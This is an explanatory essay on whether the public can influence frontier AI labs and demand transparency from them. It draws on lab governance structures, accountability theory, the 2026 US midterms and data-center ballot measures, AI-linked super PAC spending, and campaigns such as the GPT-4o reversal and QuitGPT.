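# Can the public influence frontier AI labs, and should it demand transparency from them?

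## What would count as public influence on an AI lab?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and xAI is another. These companies choose what to build, how to test it and when to release it. Their choices affect many people who don't own shares in them or work for them, and who may never have used a chatbot. People disagree about whether this wider public can change what the labs do, and whether people with little power over a company should still insist that it tell them what it is doing.

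Public influence is a change in a lab's decision that would not have happened without action by people outside its management, its investors and government. Companies and campaigners both use the term more loosely. When a lab publishes a new policy after a wave of criticism, its executives may thank the public and campaigners may announce a victory, even if the policy was finished months earlier. Ordinary employees count as part of the public here, although they are much closer to the decisions than the rest of it. A new law counts only to the extent that voters, campaigners or litigants helped bring it about.

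Some decisions also matter more than others. The core ones are whether, when and how fast to train a frontier model, use it inside the company or release it. Internal use counts because a lab can use a model for its own research before anyone outside has seen it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) adds that a release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. A campaign that targets only the release date therefore comes after the other decisions have been made.

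### Who formally controls the labs

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, formally controls OpenAI. It appoints every director of the commercial company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as returns for its shareholders. When it took that form in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

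Releases follow a separate process. An internal group assesses each model's risks, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone standing in for him decides whether the model is safe enough to release. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can then halt the release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. All of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, and Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. Those two attend the company's board meetings without a vote.

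Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, splits control between a trust and its founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, appoints and removes four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors. Members of the public have been able to buy shares since November 2026, at one vote per share, but the founders can outvote them all. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, only through the directors it appoints. It is also unclear who makes the final decision about a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit rule that sends such a decision to the board.

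Founders control the other two labs. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, where one class of shares carries ten votes each. That gives Larry Page and Sergey Brin 52% of the votes, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal to end the arrangement. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported that Musk held 85.1% of the votes in SpaceX when the company filed to go public. According to SpaceX's prospectus, he would be able to elect its board.

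So buying shares gives an outsider almost no say, and the people who do have a say sometimes present their independence as a safeguard. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident its systems were safe, and that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The promise may reassure anyone who fears impatient investors, but read literally, it also covers pressure from elected governments, one of the few kinds the public can hope to direct.

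Formal powers are also a poor guide to how people use them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, cites Kolter's testimony in court that the safety committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. The group has asked OpenAI to publish when and why the committee made these requests, because the public still doesn't know what concerns prompted them.

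### Exit, voice and accountability

People outside management can influence a lab in five main ways. They can vote for candidates who promise to regulate it, buy its products or stop buying them, campaign against it, sue it, or press for change as employees. The economist Albert Hirschman sorted such responses into exit and voice. Exit means leaving, as when a customer cancels or an engineer resigns. Voice means trying to change the organisation through complaints, protests, votes or lawsuits. Employees and customers can use both.

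Exit is usually easier than voice. In a later article on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman recalled treating exit as generally no burden unless loyalty holds people back, while voice takes time, effort and sometimes money. He also argued there that he had underrated voice, partly because people can find taking part worthwhile in itself. A complaint carries more force when the person making it could leave, but if leaving is easy, the people who would have complained loudest may leave instead.

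Only an AI lab's customers can use exit, by cancelling their subscriptions. People who fear losing their jobs to a model, or fear a catastrophe that a model might cause, can't use it unless they are also customers. Customers who switch to a rival lab may also be paying for much the same conduct. Voice is open to more people but takes more steps to affect a lab. Voters have to elect a candidate, who has to help pass a law, which an agency then has to enforce against the company. A lawsuit is more direct, but the claimant must have suffered a wrong the law recognises.

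Influence is different from accountability. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European government, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body the actor answers to. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences only have to be possible, so a court holds people to account even when it acquits them. They can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and another body may impose them. An auditor, for example, exposes waste and leaves it to parliament to act.

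Bovens distinguishes accountability from transparency and consultation. Transparency is not enough for accountability, because information can be published without any particular body examining it. Consultation is not enough either, because it gathers views before a decision, whereas accountability involves judging what the actor has already done. An AI lab could therefore publish hundreds of pages and hold a dozen listening sessions without being accountable to anyone.

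Bovens's list of possible forums covers voters and their representatives, courts, auditors and inspectors, professional peers, and civil society. He has the most doubts about civil society, because interest groups and public panels often lack any power to judge or sanction. He had public bodies in mind, but the scheme applies reasonably well to companies. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) bases its study of 43 disputes over AI on it.

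On this account, the public mostly has only parts of accountability. A customer who cancels without comment imposes a consequence on the company and may influence it, but there is no accountability because the customer receives no explanation. Someone who reads a safety report gets an explanation, or something like one, but can do nothing to the company that wrote it. The report provides transparency, and whether it leads to anything more depends on who else reads it.

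### Testing a claim of influence

Any claim that the public moved a lab has to survive four questions.

1. **Did the company change course?** This takes a record of what it planned or did before, and of what it did afterwards. An expression of concern is not a change of course.
2. **Would it have done so anyway?** Labs also change their plans because a rival has moved, a big investor has objected, a government has leaned on them or the product was not ready. A change that follows a protest may have any of these causes. Better evidence comes from internal documents, from plans that predate the pressure, or from similar companies that faced no campaign.
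3. **Did the change cost the company anything?** The cost might be money, time, staff or a lead over competitors. A cheap change can still do good, but it is weak evidence of pressure, because companies make cheap changes for all sorts of reasons.
4. **Did it last?** A lab can withdraw a product in May, while reporters are calling, and bring it back in November.

The second question is the hardest because the company usually holds the best evidence. If nobody can answer it, the claim is unproven but not necessarily false. Campaigners who take credit for a decision need evidence, and so do executives who say that they listened to the public or had planned the decision all along.

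The four questions miss some real influence. Bovens observes that actors often anticipate a forum's bad opinion and adjust their policies in advance. If a lab quietly drops a plan because its managers expect an outcry, it has responded to the public, but no outsider will see it. The test probably misses more influence at companies that watch public opinion closely.

Where a claim does survive, there remains the matter of how far the influence reached. Four steps are enough to grade it.

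| Step | What the lab does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | Makes a statement and changes nothing else | An apology, or a promise to reflect |
| Procedural change | Alters how it decides, reports or consults | A new review panel |
| Costly change at the edge of the business | Gives up something of value that is not central to its models | Dropping a product or a customer |
| Change to a core decision | Alters whether, when or how fast it trains, uses or releases a frontier model | Delaying a release by six months |

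The steps measure how close a change is to a lab's core business, which doesn't always match how much good the change does. Dropping one harmful product could protect more people than briefly delaying a model. A new procedure can also matter later if it gives someone the power to stop a release.

A hypothetical case illustrates the test. A lab called Halden plans to release a new model and a companion chatbot for teenagers in June. In April, a parents' group collects 300,000 signatures against both. Halden publishes a sympathetic letter, sets up a child-safety panel, withdraws the chatbot and delays the model until August. The parents' group announces that it has delayed a frontier model.

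Two years later, a lawsuit makes Halden's emails public. They show that engineers found a security flaw in March and that managers moved the release to August before the petition began. The delay was an expensive change to a core decision, but it would have happened without the petition, so it doesn't count as the parents' influence. The parents did influence the withdrawal of the chatbot. Managers cited the signatures when they withdrew it, and two rivals that faced no petition kept theirs. Halden lost sales, but it brought the product back under a new name ten months later. The panel, which nobody at Halden had proposed before April, still meets. The parents therefore won a lasting procedural change and a costly but temporary change to a peripheral part of the business, which is real influence but much less than they announced. Without the emails, an outsider who knew only the dates would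 probably have believed that the petition caused the delay.

### Transparency to whom?

The Halden case depends on documents whose release only a court could compel, and much of the dispute over influence becomes one about information. Transparency means disclosing a lab's models, tests, risks, rules or conduct, but it matters greatly who receives the information.

Public disclosure includes the system card, a document a lab publishes with a model to describe the model's tests and safeguards. Anyone can read it, quote it and compare it with last year's. But the lab chooses much of what goes in, has good reason to leave out details that would help an attacker, and doesn't have to reply to a reader who points out a gap.

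A regulator can receive material that would be unsafe to publish. Depending on the law, it may also be able to demand more material or fine the lab. This arrangement comes closest to accountability in Bovens's sense, but everyone else has to trust the regulator to read the material carefully and act on it.

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the lab that test its models or review its safety claims. They may have the skill to catch problems a regulator would miss, and they can examine the model itself instead of relying on the company's description of it. But they cannot give the lab orders. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that, at most labs, an outsider today can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

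The same paper proposes that a lab keep a record of each consequential decision. An outside supervisor would read the full record, while the public would read a summary showing who owned the decision, whether anyone had challenged it and what happened afterwards. In the paper's terms, even the full record provides only answerability, and accountability begins when the explanation can lead to correction or sanction. A demand that labs "be transparent" doesn't specify who should see the information or whether it can lead to either. It could mean publishing a web page, giving an agency a confidential file or letting an evaluator work inside the lab, and a company might readily agree to one while refusing the others.

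One view is that outsiders have little influence over the labs' core decisions and should work within that limit. Because they have limited time and the companies have limited patience, they do better to seek changes a lab might accept, such as changes to its procedures or peripheral parts of its business, or to persuade the few people who hold formal power. Another view is that the public should demand disclosure however little influence it has. People have a claim to know about risks that others impose on them, whether or not they can prevent those risks, and they may have so little influence partly because they know so little.

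These positions are partly compatible, since someone could hold that the public is weak and that disclosure is the most useful thing for a weak public to ask for. The remaining disagreement is partly about fairness and partly about facts, namely whether the information a lab releases reaches anyone able and willing to impose consequences, and what the drawbacks of releasing it are.

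## Do elections change what AI companies do?

Most adults can vote, while few can resign from an AI lab or sue one, but voting can influence a lab only if enough people choose candidates based on the candidates' views on AI. The US midterms of November 3, 2026 are the fullest test of this so far. Democrats won back both houses of Congress. PBS News reported in *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) that they also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on platforms hostile to data centers, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI models.

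### What voters say and what they vote on

Most Americans are wary of AI. In an AP-NORC poll shortly before the election, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Nearly three-quarters of voters in a Quinnipiac University poll said they would be more likely to back a candidate who supported stricter guardrails, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026).

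Majorities took a negative view of AI's effect on society in three poll results, though their size varied. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do more harm than good, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. In ABC's voter poll, about six in ten House voters called AI bad for society, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Pledges To Pay Its Own Power Bills, Drop NDAs* (2026). ABC and NBC sponsored the same large survey of voters, so the gap between their figures probably comes from rounding or wording rather than from who was asked. Weighing future harm against future help is a different question from calling AI good or bad. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an earlier ABC poll of all adults, in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, although half said it was good for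 them personally.

None of this shows how much AI weighs in people's votes, or its salience in political science terms, but the exit poll comes closer. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the research firm SSRS interviewed about 80,000 registered voters in all 50 states for AP and the main television networks, mostly between October 22 and November 3, with a margin of error of 0.6 points. Asked how important each of several issues was to their vote, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026) reproduced higher figures for other issues: 90% for government corruption, 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the war with Iran and 73% for immigration enforcement. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reported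 NBC's breakdown, in which 23% of voters called data centers crucial, while roughly half said that of corruption and of living costs.

Voters rated each issue separately, so they could call every issue important. When Echelon Insights made voters choose, in its *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% named AI as their top issue and 4% put it in their top two, against 46% for the cost of living. It is also unclear what the 56% had in mind. Townhall's figures label the item "AI & data centers", but CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes it as "AI data centers". A voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of human extinction could both have answered "major", and if the CBS label is accurate, the answer may have had little to do with AI models.

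AI became more important to voters during the year. In January, Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked it 29th of 39 issues but found that it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other. Opposition to data centers grew from 49% to 61% between late winter and summer in surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. Data centers also became linked to issues that ranked above AI. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, told Newsweek in *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) that voters saw builders collect tax breaks while their own bills went up, which made data centers an issue of both costs and corruption. A ranking that lists AI separately from costs and corruption may therefore understate how much data centers mattered to voters, but it probably doesn't understate how much they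 cared about how labs test their models.

### When voters' preferences become policy

Even a strong public preference may not change the law. The best-known evidence comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They checked whether the US government adopted each of 1,779 policy changes within four years of a survey asking about it, using surveys from 1981 to 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people at the middle and the 90th percentile of the income distribution, and scored the positions of the major interest groups.

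Taken alone, the preferences of middle-income people predicted policy fairly well. But when Gilens and Page put them in the same statistical model as the preferences of affluent people and interest groups, their weight fell almost to zero (0.03, against 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups). The government adopted about 45% of the changes that four-fifths of affluent people favoured, and 18% of those that only one-fifth favoured. The finding that average citizens have little independent influence therefore means that they often got what they wanted, but mainly when richer people wanted it too.

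Critics objected that the two groups rarely want different things. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reexamined the same questions and found that majorities of the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of them. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Omar Bashir, in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), used simulations to argue that when preferences overlap this much, the original model can find almost no influence for the middle class even where it has a lot. Gilens and Page replied that agreeing with the powerful is not the same as having power. That is fair, but their data include few open conflicts, so they provide little evidence about who would win one.

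Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) suggests when the public might win a conflict with business. Culpepper studied fights over the rules for company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan and concluded that business usually wins when few voters are paying attention. Politicians and reporters rely on managers' expertise on technical subjects, and legislators have little to gain from a fight that few voters will notice. If more voters start paying attention, a politician can win votes by opposing business, and lobbying becomes much less effective.

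If Culpepper's argument applies to AI, companies will lose on data centers, which people can see and hear and which they blame for their bills, but will keep control of less visible matters, such as which tests a model must pass before a lab's own staff can use it. The people who run AI companies' political campaigns seem to have reasoned similarly. Leading the Future, the largest political group backed by AI investors, planned advertisements on subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, even if that meant not mentioning AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

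### The vote on data centers

The ballot measures fit the prediction well. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists all 41 local measures decided on November 3, across ten states. Forty ended in favour of new limits or requirements. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters declined to add a review step for industrial projects.

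Other published totals differ, mostly because people counted different things. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reported at least 33 wins for restrictions because the count was unfinished. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, reports at least 50 measures because the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia covered the whole year. Of these, 47 had been decided, 46 of them in favour of limits. A consultancy quoted in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) counted 44 restrictions approved in November, and Bloomberg's report gives 43 cities. Both counts probably use a slightly broader definition of a "data center measure". By any of these counts, the number grew sharply after April, when Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed only five measures for the year.

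The measures were milder than many headlines suggested. The New Republic identified at least six outright bans, but the most common measure capped electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and some limits lasted only 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval. The National Law Review expects existing sites to benefit, because they will face less new competition and can charge higher rents. A restriction could therefore help a lab that has already secured its computing power and hurt a smaller rival that has not.

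Technology companies and their allies lost almost everywhere on an issue that voters were watching, even though they reportedly outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) takes that figure from Data Center Resistance, a group with an obvious interest in the comparison, and the true ratio may have been much lower. The measures can't settle the argument over Gilens and Page, because residents made these rules directly and didn't need a legislature to respond to them.

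The results of races for office are harder to interpret. Newsweek scored every member of Congress on AI policy from 1, a sceptic, to 5, a booster, and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day were boosters. But it did not compare them with the Republicans who kept their seats. On data centers, Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, so a broad vote against Republicans would have removed boosters whatever voters thought of AI. Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), AP's account of the same exit poll, attributes the losses mainly to inflation, corruption and President Trump.

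Some evidence suggests that data centers have a separate effect on votes. Survey researchers writing in The Conversation (2026) polled 1,000 adults in August and found that opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote for Democrats, after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. Data centers may have influenced their votes, or they may have adopted the position of candidates they already liked. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

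Politicians behaved as if the issue mattered. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development" but announced before the election that it would stop issuing new data center permits. The campaign group Public Citizen found that some permits were still going out, and the state shut down its automatic system. Nazzaro and Frazin report that Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause one "in name only", promised a moratorium on construction and won. Data centers may not have decided the race, but the prospect of voters' anger had changed what the state did months before the election.

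Voters had much less choice on the rest of AI policy. Newsweek's scores for the two parties were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and voters in the AP poll split over which party would handle AI better. Although a vote for a Democrat was a reasonably clear vote against data centers, it didn't clearly support any particular rule about how labs develop or release their models.

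### AI money on both sides

Two groups spent heavily to influence what the new Congress will do about those rules. Both work mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Leading the Future wants a single, light national approach to AI regulation. Its donors include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First supports candidates who want stricter oversight. Its parent organisation had raised $80 million when Scripps News (2026) examined the records, half of it from Anthropic.

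| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against | $15 million in support |

The sums raised come from Scripps News and the rest from Bloomberg's report after the election. Other published figures differ mostly because they measure different things. Leading the Future's $140 million was the amount donors had committed, and the $27.38 million in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* covers only primaries. Public First's spending figure is self-reported. Reported spending in support of Darline Graham, the Republican senator who unexpectedly lost in South Carolina, ranges from just over $2 million to $4.8 million, depending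 on which committees the reporter included.

Leading the Future's 41 wins, compared with Public First's 10, are a poor measure of its influence because many of its candidates were running in safe seats. A group that backs 40 candidates with a 95% chance of winning and eight with an even chance should expect 42 winners even if it spends nothing. Leading the Future lost most of its competitive races, according to WIRED reporting cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. A better measure would compare its candidates' results with those of similar candidates it didn't back.

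Spending on safe seats can still make sense. When one party is almost certain to win a district in November, its primary voters effectively choose the member of Congress, and fewer people vote in the primary. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* described how Leading the Future put money into several contested primaries in reliably Republican districts in the spring. If its money made a difference, the evidence is more likely to be in those primaries than in the November results.

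Leading the Future's best-known victory was also in a primary. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the state's law on frontier AI, ran for a Democratic nomination in Manhattan and lost in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, but Public First spent nearly twice as much on the other side. Bores also wasn't a clear favourite beforehand. In March, when the two sides had spent only $2.55 million between them, Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that Bores was narrowly ahead with 20% in Public First's poll but had 11% in Leading the Future's. Prediction markets already strongly favoured another candidate, Micah Lasher. The result alone therefore doesn't show that the attacks defeated Bores, though both supporters and critics of Leading the Future have treated it as proof of what AI money can do. The attacks may still have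 been decisive, since money spent on criticism can work differently from money spent on praise.

The victory also had drawbacks for the group. Bloomberg reports that the defeat mobilised AI safety advocates, and that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Some candidates the group helped don't share its views. Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, received over $2 million in supportive advertising and then endorsed state AI regulation that the group's funders oppose.

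Because people linked to labs paid for both campaigns, neither side's wins measure the public's power over the labs. If Congress passes the rules that Public First wants, Anthropic will get a law it paid to promote, and if Congress passes nothing, Brockman and the investors will get what they wanted. Voters may have helped in either case, but the management of at least one lab was pushing for the same result. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, spent far more than both groups together. Bloomberg puts his total at more than $445 million and Capital B puts it at $474 million, much of it for Republicans, who lost.

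Leading the Future also has the easier job because it can succeed by stopping a bill. Its spokesman pointed out after the vote that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The president can also veto any bill that passes. Gilens and Page found the same advantage for the status quo. When 80% of the public wanted a policy change, the government made it only about 43% of the time.

The next Congress won't provide a clean test of their theory. In the October ABC poll, majorities at every income level said AI carried a high risk of eliminating many jobs, so affluent voters may want regulation about as much as everyone else does. If so, a new law wouldn't show whether ordinary voters have any real influence.

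### OpenAI's compact, two days after the vote

The quickest response from a lab came on November 5, when OpenAI published a National Community Compact for its data centers. OpenAI promised to pay for all the electricity its facilities use and the grid upgrades they need, cut consumption when demand peaks, and publish water and power use for every site. It also promised local hiring goals and a separate agreement with each host community. The company wants lawmakers to write the framework into law, according to *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash* (Bass, 2026).

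OpenAI's promise most relevant to transparency is to largely stop signing nondisclosure agreements with public officials. Such agreements can bar a mayor or county official from telling residents who is planning a data center and how much power or water it will need. The Free Press Journal reports that the pledge covers only future campuses that OpenAI itself owns and operates, with exceptions for security and trade secrets. It is unclear how much the pledge will cover, because OpenAI builds much of its capacity with other companies. In Michigan, for example, its partners Oracle and Related Digital are working with the local utility on the power supply, according to OpenAI's *Stargate Community*. Existing agreements would stay in force, and the exceptions could grow if OpenAI alone decides what counts as a trade secret.

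The dates alone don't show that the election produced the compact. OpenAI said it had worked on the announcement for months and planned it before the results. That is plausible, since a framework of this kind takes more than two days to draft and OpenAI had made similar promises before. On the Stargate Community page, it had already described arrangements to protect Michigan customers from higher rates and to fund new power generation in Texas. It had also welcomed a set of community commitments by Microsoft there, so it was partly following another company.

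OpenAI planned the compact before the vote, but the most plausible account is that residents and the approaching election pushed the company towards it, and that the results themselves changed little in it. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that parts of the compact came out of conversations with residents and officials in Georgia, Ohio, Texas and other states, and that the company had spent months sharing its ideas with candidates. OpenAI had good reason to offer better terms well before November. According to the research group Data Center Watch, local opposition had disrupted at least 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Lehane credited voters afterwards, telling Bloomberg that "This is how democracy is supposed to work" in a report that The Business Times ran as *OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres amid outcry*.

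Internal drafts would help settle the matter. If the ban on nondisclosure agreements first appeared in a draft after local anger stopped a project, the case for public influence would be strong. If it appeared because Microsoft had made a similar promise, the case would be weaker, though Microsoft's own reasons would still be unknown.

The compact would cost OpenAI money, because grid upgrades are expensive and a facility that cuts its power use at peak times does less computing. But it may also save money if it speeds up project approvals, and competitors would face the same costs if a law imposed the same terms on everyone. A month later, it is too early to say whether OpenAI will keep its promises. The company has said it will report publicly on its progress, so outsiders should eventually be able to compare its published water and power figures with utility records.

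### Construction terms and core decisions

The compact sets terms for where and how OpenAI builds compute infrastructure. It doesn't cover whether the company trains a more capable model, how long it tests the model or when it releases it, and it doesn't commit OpenAI to building less. Before the election, OpenAI said in *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age* that it was looking for sites beyond its initial goal of 10 gigawatts and would significantly expand its capacity. After the election, Lehane conceded that some projects might face delays.

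Delays matter because a lab can't train or run large models without computing power. If enough places refused data centers or slowed their construction, a lab might have to train a model later or make it smaller, and local voters would have indirectly changed a core decision. This would take action in a great many places, because a developer restricted by one town can apply to the next county. The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026) reports Politico's assessment that the results were unlikely to halt the spread of data centers but could make them more expensive, and that companies might shift to states with fewer restrictions. On present evidence, elections have raised the price of building and improved the terms offered to neighbours, but there is no comparable evidence that they have changed the pace of training or release.

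Elections can affect labs more directly through new laws, but the Congress that voters chose doesn't sit until January. Newly elected Democrats may summon executives to hearings and resist attempts at preemption, in which a federal law would override state AI laws. If a lab slows down before January, it will be hard to attribute that to the election, because several lab leaders had already called for a slower pace in September.

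A clearer answer may come sooner from Texas, where AI companies want to build on an enormous scale and Hinojosa has promised an immediate moratorium. If a lab responds by moving a planned campus to another state, voters will have changed where it builds. If its records show that it postponed a training run because it couldn't find the power elsewhere, voters will have influenced one of its core decisions.

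## Can customers, protesters and campaign groups change a lab's decisions?

Customers and campaigners can put pressure on a company without waiting for an election, and sometimes they win. Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes over AI, building on Bovens's account of accountability, and looked for patterns in when this pressure succeeds. Each dispute involved identifiable people who took concrete action against an identifiable company or public body and asked for something specific. The study excluded manifestos and online arguments.

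The team searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit", which returned 296 results, and added cases from the news and from two earlier academic studies. After removing duplicates, they had 87 candidates. They screened these and kept adding cases until they learned nothing new from them, ending with 43. One researcher coded every case for who complained, what they wanted, how the institution responded and how the dispute ended, and two others each checked half. The checkers disagreed with the original coding on 12 cases, mostly because the first researcher had missed a source.

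### What decided 43 disputes over AI

Institutions usually resisted, and did so in six ways. They denied responsibility, denied or played down the harm, tried to block the challenge on legal or procedural grounds, defended the system as the best option, kept information secret, or made small concessions and put off the rest. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about fares, the airline denied responsibility, arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a tribunal made the airline pay. Idaho had more success by delaying. In 2017 the state agreed to replace a tool that set people's Medicaid budgets, and it had not finished doing so by 2026.

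Pi and colleagues identified five factors that influenced how far a challenge got:

- whether people could show a concrete harm and trace it to someone's decision
- whether the challengers formed a coalition and attracted attention
- what giving in would cost the institution, and whether it had an alternative
- whether a court or regulator could enforce a change
- how the challengers defined the problem, for example as one person's bad luck or as part of a pattern

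Strength in one factor did not make up for weakness in another. A large coalition, for instance, was no substitute for a court that could enforce its ruling.

The study sorts outcomes into four levels: relief for individuals, repair or withdrawal of the AI system, wider reform of policies or services, and little or no change. Wider reform can come before relief for individuals, as it did at Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. In October 2024, a mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. His last conversation had been with one of its chatbots. More families sued, public interest groups coordinated the cases, and the Texas attorney general opened an investigation. In October 2025, the company announced that it would stop open-ended chats for users under 18, although no family had yet won its case.

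The pause letter of March 2023 had far more famous supporters and achieved much less. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, but no pause followed. Pi and colleagues point out that the harms the letter warned about lay in the future, so nobody could trace an injury to a particular company, and that the demand threatened the commercial direction of the whole industry. Character.AI, by contrast, faced named victims and had a fairly simple remedy: it could check users' ages and keep its adult customers.

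This explanation is plausible, but the researchers derived the five factors from the same cases the factors are meant to explain and didn't test them on new ones. They also relied on disputes that had attracted publicity, so campaigners can't use the success rate among the 43 to estimate how likely their next campaign is to succeed. The researchers also didn't try to establish what each company would have done without the pressure. In the Character.AI case, some of that pressure came from a state government rather than the public.

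The study has even less evidence on frontier labs. Several cases involve Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, but most concern copyright, personal data or contracts. Only the pause letter and a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office tried to change whether or how fast a lab trained its models, and both led to little or no change. More recent cases, and some that the study left out, give a better idea of what the public can get from a frontier lab.

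### The return of GPT-4o

ChatGPT's users won the quickest reversal. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and began removing the older GPT-4o, which many people found warmer, from consumer accounts. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI allowed no transition period. One Reddit user, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Others said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*.

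On August 8, Sam Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month plan. All paying users had it again by August 12, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025).

Users' objections almost certainly brought GPT-4o back. OpenAI reversed its plan within days of carrying it out and gave those objections as the reason, while investors and regulators had no obvious interest in an old chatbot. A technical fault may have made the revolt larger. Altman wrote, in a message that Willison reproduced, that the component that chooses a model for each query had broken on launch day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Even if the fault made users angrier, their anger would still be why OpenAI restored GPT-4o.

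The reversal lasted about six months. Altman had said that usage would determine how long GPT-4o stayed and had promised plenty of notice before any removal. In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. This gave people who had described the model as a companion only about two weeks' notice.

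Users had therefore won a temporary change to a minor part of OpenAI's business. GPT-5 stayed on sale throughout. OpenAI may have saved money by giving in, because losing subscribers could have cost more than the computing power needed to run the old model. The users also wanted more of something OpenAI sold, and a company can meet that demand far more easily than a demand to sell less. Some people who worry about emotional dependence on chatbots would have preferred OpenAI to refuse.

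### The boycott over the Pentagon contract

Young left-leaning activists launched QuitGPT, the largest consumer campaign against a lab, in late January 2026, after learning that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a super PAC supporting President Trump. The campaign's website had more than 17,000 sign-ups by mid-February, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. OpenAI had not commented.

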